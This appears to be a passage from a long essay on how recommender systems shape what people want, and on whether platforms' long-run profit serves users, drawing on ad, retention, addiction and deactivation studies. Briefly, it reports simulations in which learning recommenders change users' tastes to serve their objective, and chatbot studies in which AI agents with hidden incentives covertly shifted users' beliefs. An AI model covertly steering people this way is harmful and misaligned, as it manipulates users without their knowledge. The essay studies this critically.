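| acts on that incentive systematically | Yes | Yes |
| does so without their knowledge | No | Yes |
| leaves them worse off | No | No |

The 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues discusses all five definitions. The first three are too broad. Software that teaches mathematics has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and would be useless if it didn't do so. Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for tampering has the same drawback, because the service would recommend less jazz if tastes never changed, even to the listener who asked for it. The last definition is too narrow, since it allows a company to change people in secret as long as they end up no worse off. It also requires agreement about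 what would have happened otherwise and what counts as worse.

The two listeners' cases differ only in covertness. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, a 2026 paper on chatbots, also uses this criterion, defining manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. But covertness is a matter of degree, because everyone knows that a music service recommends music but hardly anyone knows how. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns against tying the two too closely. Disclosing the second version deep in the terms of service would make it formally less secret without giving the listener any real chance to object.

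The following definitions fit these cases:

- Influence is any difference that recommendations make to what a person wants.
- Manipulation is influence that a system exerts systematically because it serves the system's objective, without the person understanding that this is happening.
- Education is influence towards an end that the person understands and accepts, and can abandon.

By these definitions, the service educates the first listener and manipulates the second. Harm affects how serious the manipulation is, but not whether it took place. A service that only predicted the next song, and happened to spread a taste for jazz, would influence listeners without manipulating them. If someone knows about the influence and objects but has no real alternative, the 2023 paper calls it coercion.

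A platform can't distinguish these cases by preferences alone, because both listeners now rank jazz equally high. Edelman and colleagues raise this objection to preference models in general, because such models record what people favour but not whether they came to favour it through reflection or under pressure.

### What deployed systems show

All three simulations show that learning systems can find and use an opportunity to change people. They can't show how large the opportunity is on a real platform, because the researchers designed the simulated users so that a system would do better by changing them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on this incentive, and that not all real settings will be like that.

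The X experiment is field evidence that a recommender can influence people's opinions, but it doesn't show that the system shifted them because doing so served its objective. A one-step ranking formula like X's can move opinions as a side effect. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note that the spread of angry posts and clickbait is consistent with recommenders having learned to exploit users' reactions, but that supply and demand may explain part of it.

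Reinforcement learning is also less common in practice than in research. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe it as promising but still largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. YouTube's watch page is an important exception, although a reward based on one session leaves less time to change someone's tastes than a reward that covers months. Small changes can still add up over many sessions.

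Some research aims at much longer horizons. *PrefRec* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2022), a project with researchers from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, trains a reward by comparing records of how people used a service. A human or a program marks the better record in each pair, favouring records in which the user goes from low to high activity. The paper treats rising activity as a sign of satisfaction. But the teenager's record would show rising activity whether or not the clips were good for him, so this reward would favour the change in dispute.

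Experiments on chatbots provide more direct evidence that hidden aims can affect people. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites recent work in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs during everyday advice conversations, at least in the short term. Because the agents already had these incentives, the result shows that such influence can work, but it doesn't show that a recommender trained on engagement would learn to use it.

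Outsiders would struggle to find out whether a recommender manipulates its users' tastes, because most platforms keep their systems secret, and a company that discovered manipulation in its own feed would have good reason not to publish the finding. A platform could test for it by training two versions of its recommender that differ only in their horizon and assigning users to them at random. After some months, it would offer both groups the same varied selection of items, chosen by neither system. If the long-horizon group's tastes had moved further towards whatever is easiest to engage people with, the horizon would be the cause. An ordinary holdout experiment that measured only retention couldn't show this, because people return more often both when a feed serves them better and when it has made their tastes easier to satisfy.

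## The argument that long-run profit serves users

Return visits can't show whether a feed has served its users or changed them, but there is a commercial reason to expect the difference to come out in the end. A company that treats its users badly should eventually lose them, along with the income they would have brought. If that is right, patience alone would do much to close the incentive gap. The argument has four premises:

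1. Users leave a service that serves them badly.
2. Their leaving costs the platform more than it gains in the short run by serving them badly.
3. The platform can measure this.
4. The platform acts on what it measures.

If all four assumptions are true, a platform that pursues long-run profit will also serve its users' long-run interests. The first is doubtful because people may stay with a service that does not benefit them. The other three can fail even if unhappy users leave in time.

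### What a lost user costs

Suppose a user brings in a margin of m each month, and the probability that they will still be a user a month later is r. The platform values money that arrives a month later at d times its face value. The user is then worth:

value = m + m × dr + m × (dr)² + … = m/(1 − dr)

Suppose the platform now adds advertisements that raise the monthly margin by 5 per cent and lower monthly retention from 95 to 94.5 per cent.

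| | Before (m = 1, r = 0.95) | After (m = 1.05, r = 0.945) | After, if nobody leaves because of it (m = 1.05, r = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient platform (d = 0.99) | 16.8 | 16.3 | 17.6 |
| Impatient platform (d = 0.8) | 4.17 | 4.30 | 4.38 |

Showing the ads loses the patient platform about 3 per cent of the user's value to it, so it should leave them out, while the impatient platform gains about 3 per cent. If nobody leaves because of the ads, they are profitable at any horizon, and a platform's patience does not protect users from them.

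The two choices are equally good when d is 0.952. At that rate, a company would value a dollar due in a year at only 56 cents, compared with 89 cents when d is 0.99. Ordinary investors are more patient than that, so discounting alone is a poor reason to doubt the argument. A better reason is that the loss from the added ads shows up late. Ignoring discounting, the ads bring in more money in each of the first ten months, and the running total stays ahead for two years. Anyone who checked the total after one year would find it 2.3 per cent higher and call the change a success.

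For the patient platform, a fall in monthly retention from 95 to 94.7 per cent is enough to cancel the gain. That is three more people in every thousand leaving each month. The true cost may be higher, because someone who leaves a social network also gives their friends less reason to stay, or lower if some of those who leave come back.

### Too many advertisements

Google's search advertising team tested whether poor ads cost the company money later because they teach people to ignore ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang describe the method in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. One group of users sees a changed set of ads for about three months. A second group sees the same ads, but Google picks new members for it each day from people who normally see the unchanged ads. On any given day both groups see ads chosen in the same way, so any difference in their click rates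 must come from what the first group saw earlier. For example, if the one-day group clicked on 10 of every thousand ads and the long-term group on 9, three months of the changed ads would have made people 10 per cent less willing to click.

The team followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. Users' willingness to click drifted up or down, depending on the quality of the ads they had seen, and then levelled off. Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for this effect. It later cut the ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), the research paper on the same work, suggests that websites in general could carry fewer ads with a "long-term neutral, or even positive" effect on their income.

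These experiments mostly measured whether people clicked, not whether they left. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, criticizes the paper for not reporting how much of the gain came from users staying. The result still strengthens the argument in one respect, because bad ads lowered m in the formula, whatever their effect on r. A platform can therefore lose money by serving people badly even if none of them leave.

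There is also evidence that people use a service less when its ads annoy them. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* reports that people who saw intrusive ads on Yahoo's front page produced up to 6 per cent less traffic, and that the reduction continued over sixty days. Gwern switched banner ads on and off in two-day blocks on a personal website for nine months of 2017, having decided beforehand that losing more than about 3 per cent of traffic would be too much. The estimated loss was 9.7 per cent, so Gwern removed the ads. The music service Pandora varied its ad load for much longer. *Evaluating for the Long Term*, a 2026 review by Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, reports that the effects at Pandora after a year could be more than double those after two months.

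On LinkedIn, however, showing more ads raised revenue. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) applied Google's method to LinkedIn's mobile app, with about a million members at each of several ad densities. More ads also lowered both clicks per ad and activity in the feed. Over three months, people learned to ignore the ads, but this effect was much smaller than the immediate gain in revenue. It was still growing when the researchers reported their results, so the final balance could be less favourable to the company.

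Facebook has the longest-running comparison, having kept ads out of the main feed for a random 0.5 per cent of users since 2013. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, four of whom work at Meta, asked 53,083 users, some with ads and some without, whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a sum between $5 and $100. A few of those who accepted, chosen at random, then received the offer for real. The median user with ads wanted $31.04 and the median user without ads wanted $31.95, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with ads spent 9.4 per cent less time on Facebook, but they had been members for slightly longer on average, so the ads do not seem to have driven people away. In a separate experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to hide 82 per cent of the ads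 on Facebook, and users spent only 6 per cent more time there.

Facebook's ads therefore closely resemble the case in the last column of the table, since they provide nearly all of the company's income and hardly anyone leaves over them. They would be a clear case of profit at users' expense only if they made people worse off. Perhaps they don't, since some ads are useful. The data can't settle the question, but they are consistent with ads making the median user worse off by the equivalent of about $3 a month, when Facebook was earning an average of $3.18 a month from each user worldwide.

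Google's experience and LinkedIn's are easy to reconcile if the two companies started from different places. Take three ad loads, again with invented figures:

| Ad load | m | r | Value (d = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1.0 | 0.950 | 16.8 |
| Medium | 1.2 | 0.945 | 18.6 |
| Heavy | 1.3 | 0.935 | 17.5 |

A patient platform gains by cutting a heavy ad load or adding to a light one. Either way it ends at the medium load, although people leave faster there than they would with fewer ads. Long-run profit therefore rules out the worst treatment of users without leading to the best. Users wouldn't necessarily choose the lightest load, since ads pay for the service, but the platform picks the load that earns the most, which may not be the one that suits them best.

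### Clickbait, tabloid videos and notifications

Ads are a mild test of the argument, because people can usually recognise an ad and skip it. Posts that attract people and then disappoint them are harder to avoid, and here the evidence for the argument is better. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook removed several measures of quality from the formula that ranked the feeds of a random group of users. The most important measure had pushed down clickbait and "ads farms". After a month, the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users.

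YouTube made a change in the other direction, lowering the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. After three weeks, watch time had fallen by 0.5 per cent. After three months, it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group with the old ranking. A company that stopped either test after three or four weeks would have misjudged the change's long-run effect on its business.

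In an even longer experiment, described by Sigerson and colleagues, Facebook sent some users only the notifications that were relevant to them. Those users spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they spent more time there than the control group. One plausible reason is that people learn to ignore notifications when too many are irrelevant, much as Google's users learned to ignore poor ads. Microsoft found a similar delayed response when it deliberately made Bing's search results worse for a test. People had to refine their searches more to finish the same task, which a careless analyst might have mistaken for rising engagement, but they gradually came back less often.

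Instagram has since cut its notifications too, though with less informative results. Meta (2022) explains that it sent fewer to very active users, who would see new posts without a prompt. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that a later system reduced the daily number again and raised the share that people tapped. The higher share is weak evidence of a benefit. If someone taps two notifications out of ten, and the app drops five that they would have ignored, the share doubles from 20 to 40 per cent, although the person still taps the same two.

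Pestering people can also remain profitable. Pinterest tested badges, the small markers on an app's icon that show there is something new to see inside. The badges raised the number of daily users by 7 per cent at first, and in a test that ran for over a year the increase settled at 2.5 per cent. People may have welcomed the reminder, or they may just have found the badge hard to ignore. Either way, Pinterest had a commercial reason to keep the badges.

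Most of these reports came from companies or their staff, who could choose what to make public. Facebook's test of quality measures is an exception, which became public through leaked internal documents and a journalist's book. The experts at the 2026 workshop thought that published work exaggerates how often effects reverse in the long run, because reversals make better stories. The cases show that exploiting users sometimes costs a platform more than it brings in, but they don't show how often this happens.

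A campaign on a large short-video platform shows that a long-run gain in usage can be bad for users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines an attempt to encourage users to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted the ranking of short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest. It applied the boost to a random group of users, whose late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent during the campaign week compared with the control group. Their overall use of the platform rose by 2.18 per cent, and some of the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended.

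Luo and colleagues think that the campaign accidentally gave the recommender data it had lacked. Some users liked celebrity videos more than the recommender had estimated, but it had shown them too few to correct the estimate. With the new data, it kept showing them more of these videos after the campaign. Those users may well have had a better feed as a result, but they also slept less. The campaign was a success by the platform's long-run usage figures, although it had the opposite of its intended effect.

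### How well a platform can measure the long run

Large platforms have enough users to detect very small effects. An experiment needs roughly 85,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in monthly retention from 95 to 94.7 per cent, and Facebook or YouTube could assign many times that number. Time limits these experiments more than the number of users does. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and that a typical one lasts between three days and three months. On social media, a change in ranking takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users.

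If the effect grows along an exponential curve, a two-week test will capture only 28 per cent of it. The sample size an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting this fraction takes about 13 times as many people as detecting the full effect. Even then, the company has to rely on the assumed curve to estimate the remaining 72 per cent.

In practice, companies extrapolate from short tests, and most of the workshop's participants were fairly comfortable with this. They agreed that an effect seldom switches between positive and negative over time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, compared forecasts from 14 days of data at Netflix with the results after 63 days. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95 per cent of the time, but the forecasts identified only 65 to 79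 per cent of the changes that the later results would have justified launching. The high overall agreement is probably due in large part to tests that showed no clear effect at either date. Some reversals may also take longer than 63 days to appear, since the effect in Facebook's experiment with quality measures reversed at some point between one month and two years.

The workshop identified three kinds of change for which reversals are more common: changes to signals of quality or relevance, aggressive charging in games, and some experiments with prices. Removing quality signals and charging players aggressively both bring short-term gains by giving users a worse deal, which is the situation the argument is about. A rule of thumb can fail in these cases even if it works for nearly all of a company's 10,000 tests, because most of those tests have nothing to do with exploiting anyone.

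A company's past experiments won't necessarily correct the rule. Teams usually stop a test that begins very badly, so they collect little evidence about changes that start with a loss and end with a gain. YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos and Facebook's filter on notifications both started with a loss. Short tests also include too large a share of heavy users, because people who rarely open an app may not open it during the test. On LinkedIn, the response to ads changed most over time among less active members.

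Departures can distort the results in another way. Li (2026), a researcher at Huawei, warns that a change to a streaming service can look good in the short term and neutral in the long term, yet lower total value because some subscribers have cancelled. An average over the remaining subscribers would leave out the value lost when the others cancelled.

Analysts sometimes try to avoid long experiments by searching ordinary usage records for early behaviour that correlates with staying on the platform. But keen users would mostly have stayed anyway, and when researchers checked such methods against Pandora's 21-month experiment, the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Even a relationship found in real experiments can stop holding once staff start to target the early measure, an instance of Goodhart's law. One workshop participant gave the example of a company where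 changes that raise activity on day 7 also tend to raise it on day 60. A team there could raise the day-7 figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, which might not increase activity on day 60.

All of this makes long-run effects expensive to measure, but platforms can still measure them. At least seven of the platforms have tested a single feature for three months or more, and workshop participants agreed that a company learns a great deal from even a few such tests.

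### Whether coming back means that the time was well spent

Even a platform that could predict exactly which posts bring people back would need return visits to be a good sign that the service is worth returning to. Research at Meta casts some doubt on whether they are. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) surveyed users of a large social media platform in 18 countries right after it recommended a video to them. Some people said how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like that one, which the paper calls "retentive relevance". Others answered "Was this video worth your time?" or said how well the video matched their interests. Each question drew between 59,000 and 76,000 responses.

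The researchers then trained a model to predict whether each person would come back the next day and watch more than a token number of videos. They started with data on the person's past activity, the video and how the person had reacted to it, and tried adding each survey answer in turn. The share of correct predictions was:

| Data used | All users | Users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| No survey | 78.0% | 73.0% |
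| With likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| With "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| With match to interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. Meta's team then built a model to estimate how any user would answer that question about any video, and used the estimates to move videos up or down the feed. In a 14-day experiment, the number of sessions per user rose by 0.030, with a margin of error of 0.026. Reports of bad content fell by 1.36, and uses of the "not interested" button fell by 2.6.

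The heading of the paper's results table gives the changes in per cent, but the note underneath gives them in percentage points. Only per cent makes sense for sessions, because a number of sessions is not itself a percentage. On that reading, the new ranking produced about one additional session for every 3,300, and the true increase could be close to zero. The drop in complaints is larger and more certain, and it suggests that people were seeing fewer videos they disliked. Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that ranking by people's intention to return aligns the platform's growth with the user's experience.

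Their own survey makes that conclusion harder to accept. If people returned because their time had been well spent, knowing whether they thought a video was worth their time should help at least a little to predict their return. For users as a whole, it did not improve the prediction at all. The late-night viewer could truthfully say that the clips were barely worth her time and that she would very likely be back for more tomorrow, and a feed that ranked clips by how likely she was to return would keep her up again.

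The study doesn't prove that people return to things they consider a waste of time, because its results have less worrying explanations. The question about returning has an advantage, since it asks people to forecast the same thing the model has to predict, and someone who opens the app every day may answer "very likely" after almost any video. One video is also a small part of anyone's day. Different people answered the different questions, and "worth your time" might be better at predicting who is still using the app in a year than who returns the next morning. The study does show that when a company chooses its survey questions by how well they predict retention, it keeps the question about returning and drops the one that asks users whether their time was well spent.

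### What staff gain by acting on it

A company that knows its long-run interests still has to act on them. Google did so when it halved its mobile ads, and Facebook has built a longer horizon into its ranking. Lada, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling*, describe a system that takes into account how today's feed affects what creators post tomorrow. In the paper's simplest case, viewers would enjoy a post by one creator more, but that creator will post nothing next time whatever happens. A second creator will post again only if someone responds now. With v₁ and v₂ as the enjoyment that each creator's post brings, and β as the weight on the future, the system should show the second creator's post if

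(1 + β) × v₂ > v₁

If v₁ is 0.8 and v₂ is 0.5, a patient system with β = 0.9 shows the second creator (0.95 against 0.8), while one with β = 0.5 shows the first (0.75 against 0.8). Facebook gave a random 2 per cent of creators more prominence among their followers to find out which ones respond to encouragement. These creators received 26 per cent more likes and posted 0.19 per cent more. The average response was tiny, but a model trained on the results could identify a group that responded more strongly, and Facebook used such models to rank its feed. This is a real investment in the future, but it is an easy case, because more posts that people like tomorrow will raise the same engagement figures the company already tracks.

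When the long-run gain requires a short-run loss, employees with targets to meet have to accept the loss. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* reports that many companies tie performance reviews, bonuses and promotions closely to engagement. It adds that most platforms keep no holdout group for longer than a business quarter. In its example, a team tries sending fewer annoying notifications, sees daily use dip, and drops the idea before the benefit can appear.

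The running total from the added ads at the start of this section stays ahead for two years, so a team whose bonus depends on results after six or twelve months will earn it by making a change that costs its employer money. This can happen even if nobody is short-sighted. Suppose a manager is as patient as the patient platform but has a 5 per cent chance each month of moving to another job, and gets no credit or blame for what happens afterwards. The manager's effective discount factor is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. That is below the dividing line of 0.952, so the ads are worth having for the manager but not for the company.

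Forecasts of long-run effects could in principle correct this by giving staff credit now for benefits that will arrive next year. Sigerson and colleagues found that decision-makers distrust such forecasts when nobody can explain why the predicted number changed, and that one confident prediction that proves wrong can damage their trust for a long time. The participants therefore preferred simple measures, often the short-run value of the figure they cared about. This is sensible for most changes to an app, but for the few that exploit users, it brings back the error that the forecasts were supposed to remove.

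A company could instead delay part of each bonus until a two-year holdout ends. With the figures in the first table, that would be barely long enough for the losses to equal the gains, and many of the staff would have left by then. The delay would also work only where the ads drive people away, because otherwise the team would earn its bonus however long the company waited.

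## Why users may stay with a service that does not benefit them

The argument that pursuing long-run profit will lead a platform to serve its users well works only if badly served users leave. But they may stay out of habit, because their friends use the service, or because there is no better alternative.

### Habit and weak self-control

Economists call a product addictive if using it today makes people want it more tomorrow (habit formation) and people use it more than they would have chosen in advance (a self-control problem). In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) measured the two separately. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through ads on Facebook and Instagram. Each participant installed an app that recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

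To measure habit, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. The group still spent 19 minutes a day less on the apps than other participants in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

To measure self-control, the researchers let a random group set daily time limits for each app. A limit took effect the next day, and in most cases users couldn't override it immediately. Participants weren't paid to set limits, but use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks, and 78 per cent of the group kept limits that constrained their use until the end. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limits, which they would have had no reason to do if they found it easy to stop.

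The experiment also tested Becker and Murphy's theory that addicts plan ahead. The researchers announced the payments three weeks in advance. A rational addict would start cutting down at once, because a weaker habit would make the paid weeks easier. Participants cut down only slightly, by about 12 per cent of what the researchers' model predicts for people who take full account of habit. They understood the habit well enough to forecast quite accurately how long the effect of the payments would last, but they didn't act on that understanding.

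From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that participants would have used the apps 48 minutes a day less, or 31 per cent, if they had had no self-control problems. This is more than double the direct effect of the limits, because overuse on one day also increases the desire to use the apps on later days. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habit affects demand. It also relies on volunteers whom the researchers guided through setting limits that matched their own ideal use, and simply offering the limits would probably have had a smaller effect. The experiment took place at the start of the pandemic, before short videos had spread to most platforms, and included nobody under 18.

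People can overuse a service and still be better off having it. In a later policy paper, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. They compare this with estimates that a single platform's benefits to its American users are worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year. On those figures, most people have good reason to keep their accounts, even if they would like to use them less.

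The premise that users will leave a service that does not benefit them therefore misses part of the problem. A platform that sells advertising earns money from the extra 48 minutes, and a user who values the other two hours or so won't quit over them. Participants also varied widely around the average. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of them and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

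### Paying people to leave

Paying people to give up a service is a more direct way to find out whether they would be better off without it. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind, which studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. The team, which included researchers at Meta, offered a random 27 per cent of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. It offered the others $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone experienced leaving.

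Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the previous four weeks. On an index of the three answers, those who had left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better than those who had left for one week, and those who had left Instagram scored 0.041 better. An improvement of 0.06 would move someone in the middle of the group ahead of about two more people in every hundred. Psychological interventions improve similar measures by 0.27 on average. In the "Digital Addiction" experiment, paying people to cut down raised well-being by 0.09, mainly because they could concentrate better. The effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were too small to distinguish from zero.

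The magazine Reason (2025) objected that the Instagram result is not statistically significant after adjustment for the number of outcomes tested. The paper itself reports that the adjustment raises the p-value from 0.016 to 0.14, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The Facebook result is significant with or without the adjustment. Participants also knew how long they had stayed away, which may have influenced their answers. The experiment excluded the people who valued the platforms most, because anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave couldn't take part.

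Some participants let the researchers record which apps they used. They spent most of the time they saved by leaving Facebook, and all of the time they saved by leaving Instagram, on other phone apps. The results therefore compare Facebook with other apps more than with time spent with friends. Each participant also left while nearly everyone they knew stayed, so the experiment can't show how people would feel if their friends left too.

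### When friends are the reason to stay

Imagine a student who would be happiest if a certain app didn't exist. Her friends all use it, so she misses their jokes and plans if she stays off. Suppose the app affects her well-being as follows:

| | Her friends use the app | Nobody uses the app |
|---|---|---|
| She uses it | −10 | – |
| She doesn't use it | −60 | 0 |

She will use the app, since −10 is better than −60. If a researcher asks how much she would have to be paid to quit the app, she will say 50. Economists call this amount her consumer surplus and usually take it as the benefit she gets from the product. But she is 10 worse off than if the app had never existed.

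Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, separate the two comparisons. Let u(1, X) be a person's utility from using a free product when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) their utility from not using it. Then:

individual surplus = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

product market surplus = u(1, X) − u(0, 0)

A person is in a trap if their individual surplus is positive and their product market surplus is negative, meaning they would be worse off if they quit alone but better off if the product didn't exist. Standard measures miss this because they assume that a product's users don't affect non-users, which makes the two surpluses equal. The Facebook users who wanted about $31 to give up the service for a month were imagining that everyone else would stay. Their answers show that they would be worse off if they quit alone, but not that they benefit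 from Facebook's existence.

To estimate both quantities, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed American college students in the summer of 2023. The final samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Each student chose between keeping their account and deactivating it for four weeks at a range of prices. A computer would then draw an offer for a student selected at random, and the deal would go ahead only if that student's answers had accepted such an amount. Naming a false price could therefore cost a student a deal they wanted. The average answers were:

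| Who deactivates for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| The student, after the researchers have asked other participating students to do so for money | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| All participating students at the university, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

About 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would pay something for everyone to stop using the platform. For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions about navigation apps such as Google Maps. Users valued these apps less when everyone would lose them together, but the value was still large and positive. General hostility to technology companies therefore doesn't explain the results for social media. Users who preferred a world without their platform most often said they stayed for fear of missing out, which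 was the main reason for 76 per cent of them on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok.

One reason to doubt the amounts is that students may not have expected the campus-wide shutdown to happen. It would go ahead only if the researchers recruited more than two-thirds of a university's students, but their recruitment panel covered about 7 per cent of undergraduates on average. Still, students in the Instagram survey put the chance of a shutdown at about 45 per cent, and those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform's existence.

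Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and those who refused may like the platforms more. Among Instagram users, 57 per cent of those who agreed said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 39 per cent of those who refused. Weighted by group size, the figure across both groups is about 47 per cent.

The answers about TikTok are harder to reconcile. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 33 per cent of TikTok users would prefer a world without it, far fewer than would pay for everyone to deactivate their accounts. Perhaps many students would enjoy a month off together but would want TikTok back afterwards.

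The amounts are also puzzling. TikTok users wanted $39 to leave even after most other participants had presumably gone, yet would pay $24 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. If both cases empty the app equally, users must value being one of the few left on TikTok at $63 more than being on it as it is now. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that people enjoy having what others lack. Students also may not have fully imagined an app that most of their friends had left. Some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, that promotes collective breaks from social media, which gives them a commercial interest in the finding.

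These doubts are more about the size of the trap than its existence. Even on the lowest figures, about a third of TikTok users and nearly half of Instagram users stay on a platform that they would rather nobody used. This is a more serious problem for the premise than habit, because someone with perfect self-control can be in the same position. People in this position stay with a service that makes them worse off until using it becomes worse than being the only person who doesn't.

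A platform can exploit this by making it worse to stay away. TikTok hides comments from people without an account, and X hides full threads. Suppose a new feature lowers the student's value of staying off the app from −60 to −70 and changes nothing for users. She now needs 60 instead of 50 to leave. Retention would rise, although the feature has benefited nobody.

Some parents have found a way round a similar problem with smartphones. Families who sign the American pledge "Wait Until 8th" promise not to give their child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade. The promise takes effect only when at least ten families from the same school year have signed, so no family has to act alone.

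### Users who are right to stay

Many people do gain from these services. In Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment, 40 per cent of TikTok users and 54 per cent of Instagram users would not pay to have everyone deactivate their accounts. About 42 per cent of participants in the "Digital Addiction" experiment didn't want to change how much they used their phones, and only 19 per cent felt that their phones made their lives worse. Young people in particular may find friends with similar backgrounds whom they would never have met near home.

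The estimates of $50 billion to over $300 billion a year are weaker evidence of this. Researchers usually obtain such figures by asking how much money people would have to be paid to leave a platform while others stay, so the figures include the harm of being left out. If the students are typical, the benefit of a platform's existence could be much smaller, and for some groups negative.

### Whether competition helps

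If people stay with a service because they have no better alternative, a new rival might let them leave. In the competition part of his simulation, Carvalho had several recommenders operate among 1,000 simulated people. Each person used one recommender and sometimes switched to a neighbour's, and was more likely to switch if the neighbour was doing better.

In Carvalho's tests, only 6 per cent of people ended up cooperating when everyone used a recommender meant to represent maximising engagement. When 90 per cent of people started with that recommender and 10 per cent with a newcomer that recommended cooperative partners, the newcomer's share grew to 56 per cent, and 47 per cent of people ended up cooperating. In a separate test, the engagement recommender did not spread when it was the newcomer.

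Real competition may work less well than it did in Carvalho's simulation. The simulated population was too large to train recommenders on, so he used simple rules instead. His "engagement" recommender suggested partners at random and could not build habits in its users. The simulated people also copied whoever was doing better, which assumes that they could see who was better off and were free to switch. Habit and the pull of friends make both assumptions doubtful. Carvalho suggests that a recommender trained to compete might treat people well until it dominated, then exploit them.

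Competition can even make matters worse if people choose what tempts them. Anwar and colleagues model one service and treat whatever else the user might do as fixed, but it is easy to extend their rule, by which people weigh an item's value (enrichment) against its immediate pull (temptation), to two rivals. With invented values, three kinds of video would score as follows:

| Video | Enrichment | Temptation | Score if enrichment weighs 0.4 | Score if enrichment weighs 0.6 |
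|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding but slow | 8 | 2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Hard to put down | 2 | 8 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

Suppose two services share an audience by showing balanced videos, and enrichment has a weight of 0.4 in viewers' choices. If one service switches to videos that are hard to put down, it takes the whole audience, and its rival has to follow. They then share the audience again, but viewers get an enrichment of 2 instead of 5. If enrichment has a weight of 0.6, competition pushes both services towards the rewarding videos. Competition therefore gives people more of whatever governs their choices, which benefits them only if they choose mainly by value.

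If enrichment has a weight of 0.4 and the viewer's only alternative scores 4.0, a service with no rivals could show the rewarding videos and keep its audience, though it might not choose to. If a rival offered more tempting videos, the service could no longer do both. Even services with worthwhile aims face this pressure. Anwar and colleagues cite Luis von Ahn, co-founder of the language-learning app Duolingo, who has spoken of making learning as addictive as social media so that it can compete with the other apps on people's phones.

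Allcott and colleagues (2026) point out that having few social networks may weaken companies' incentive to compete in ways that benefit users. But Bursztyn and colleagues warn that adding networks may not remove the trap. A student whose friends are spread over three apps may feel that she has to use all three.

### Advertising and subscription

A platform's business model affects which of these problems it profits from. Suppose it costs a video service 5 cents an hour to serve a user. It can either show ads that bring in 20 cents an hour or charge $10 a month. Its monthly profit from one user is then:

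| Hours watched per month | With advertising | With a subscription |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.30 | $9.90 |
| 20 | $3.00 | $9.00 |
| 60 | $9.00 | $7.00 |

An ad-funded service earns 30 times as much from someone who watches for 60 hours as from someone who watches for two, so it profits directly from weak self-control. Extra viewing costs a subscription service money. People also tend to be calmer when deciding whether to subscribe than when watching a video at midnight, so they may give enrichment more weight in that decision.

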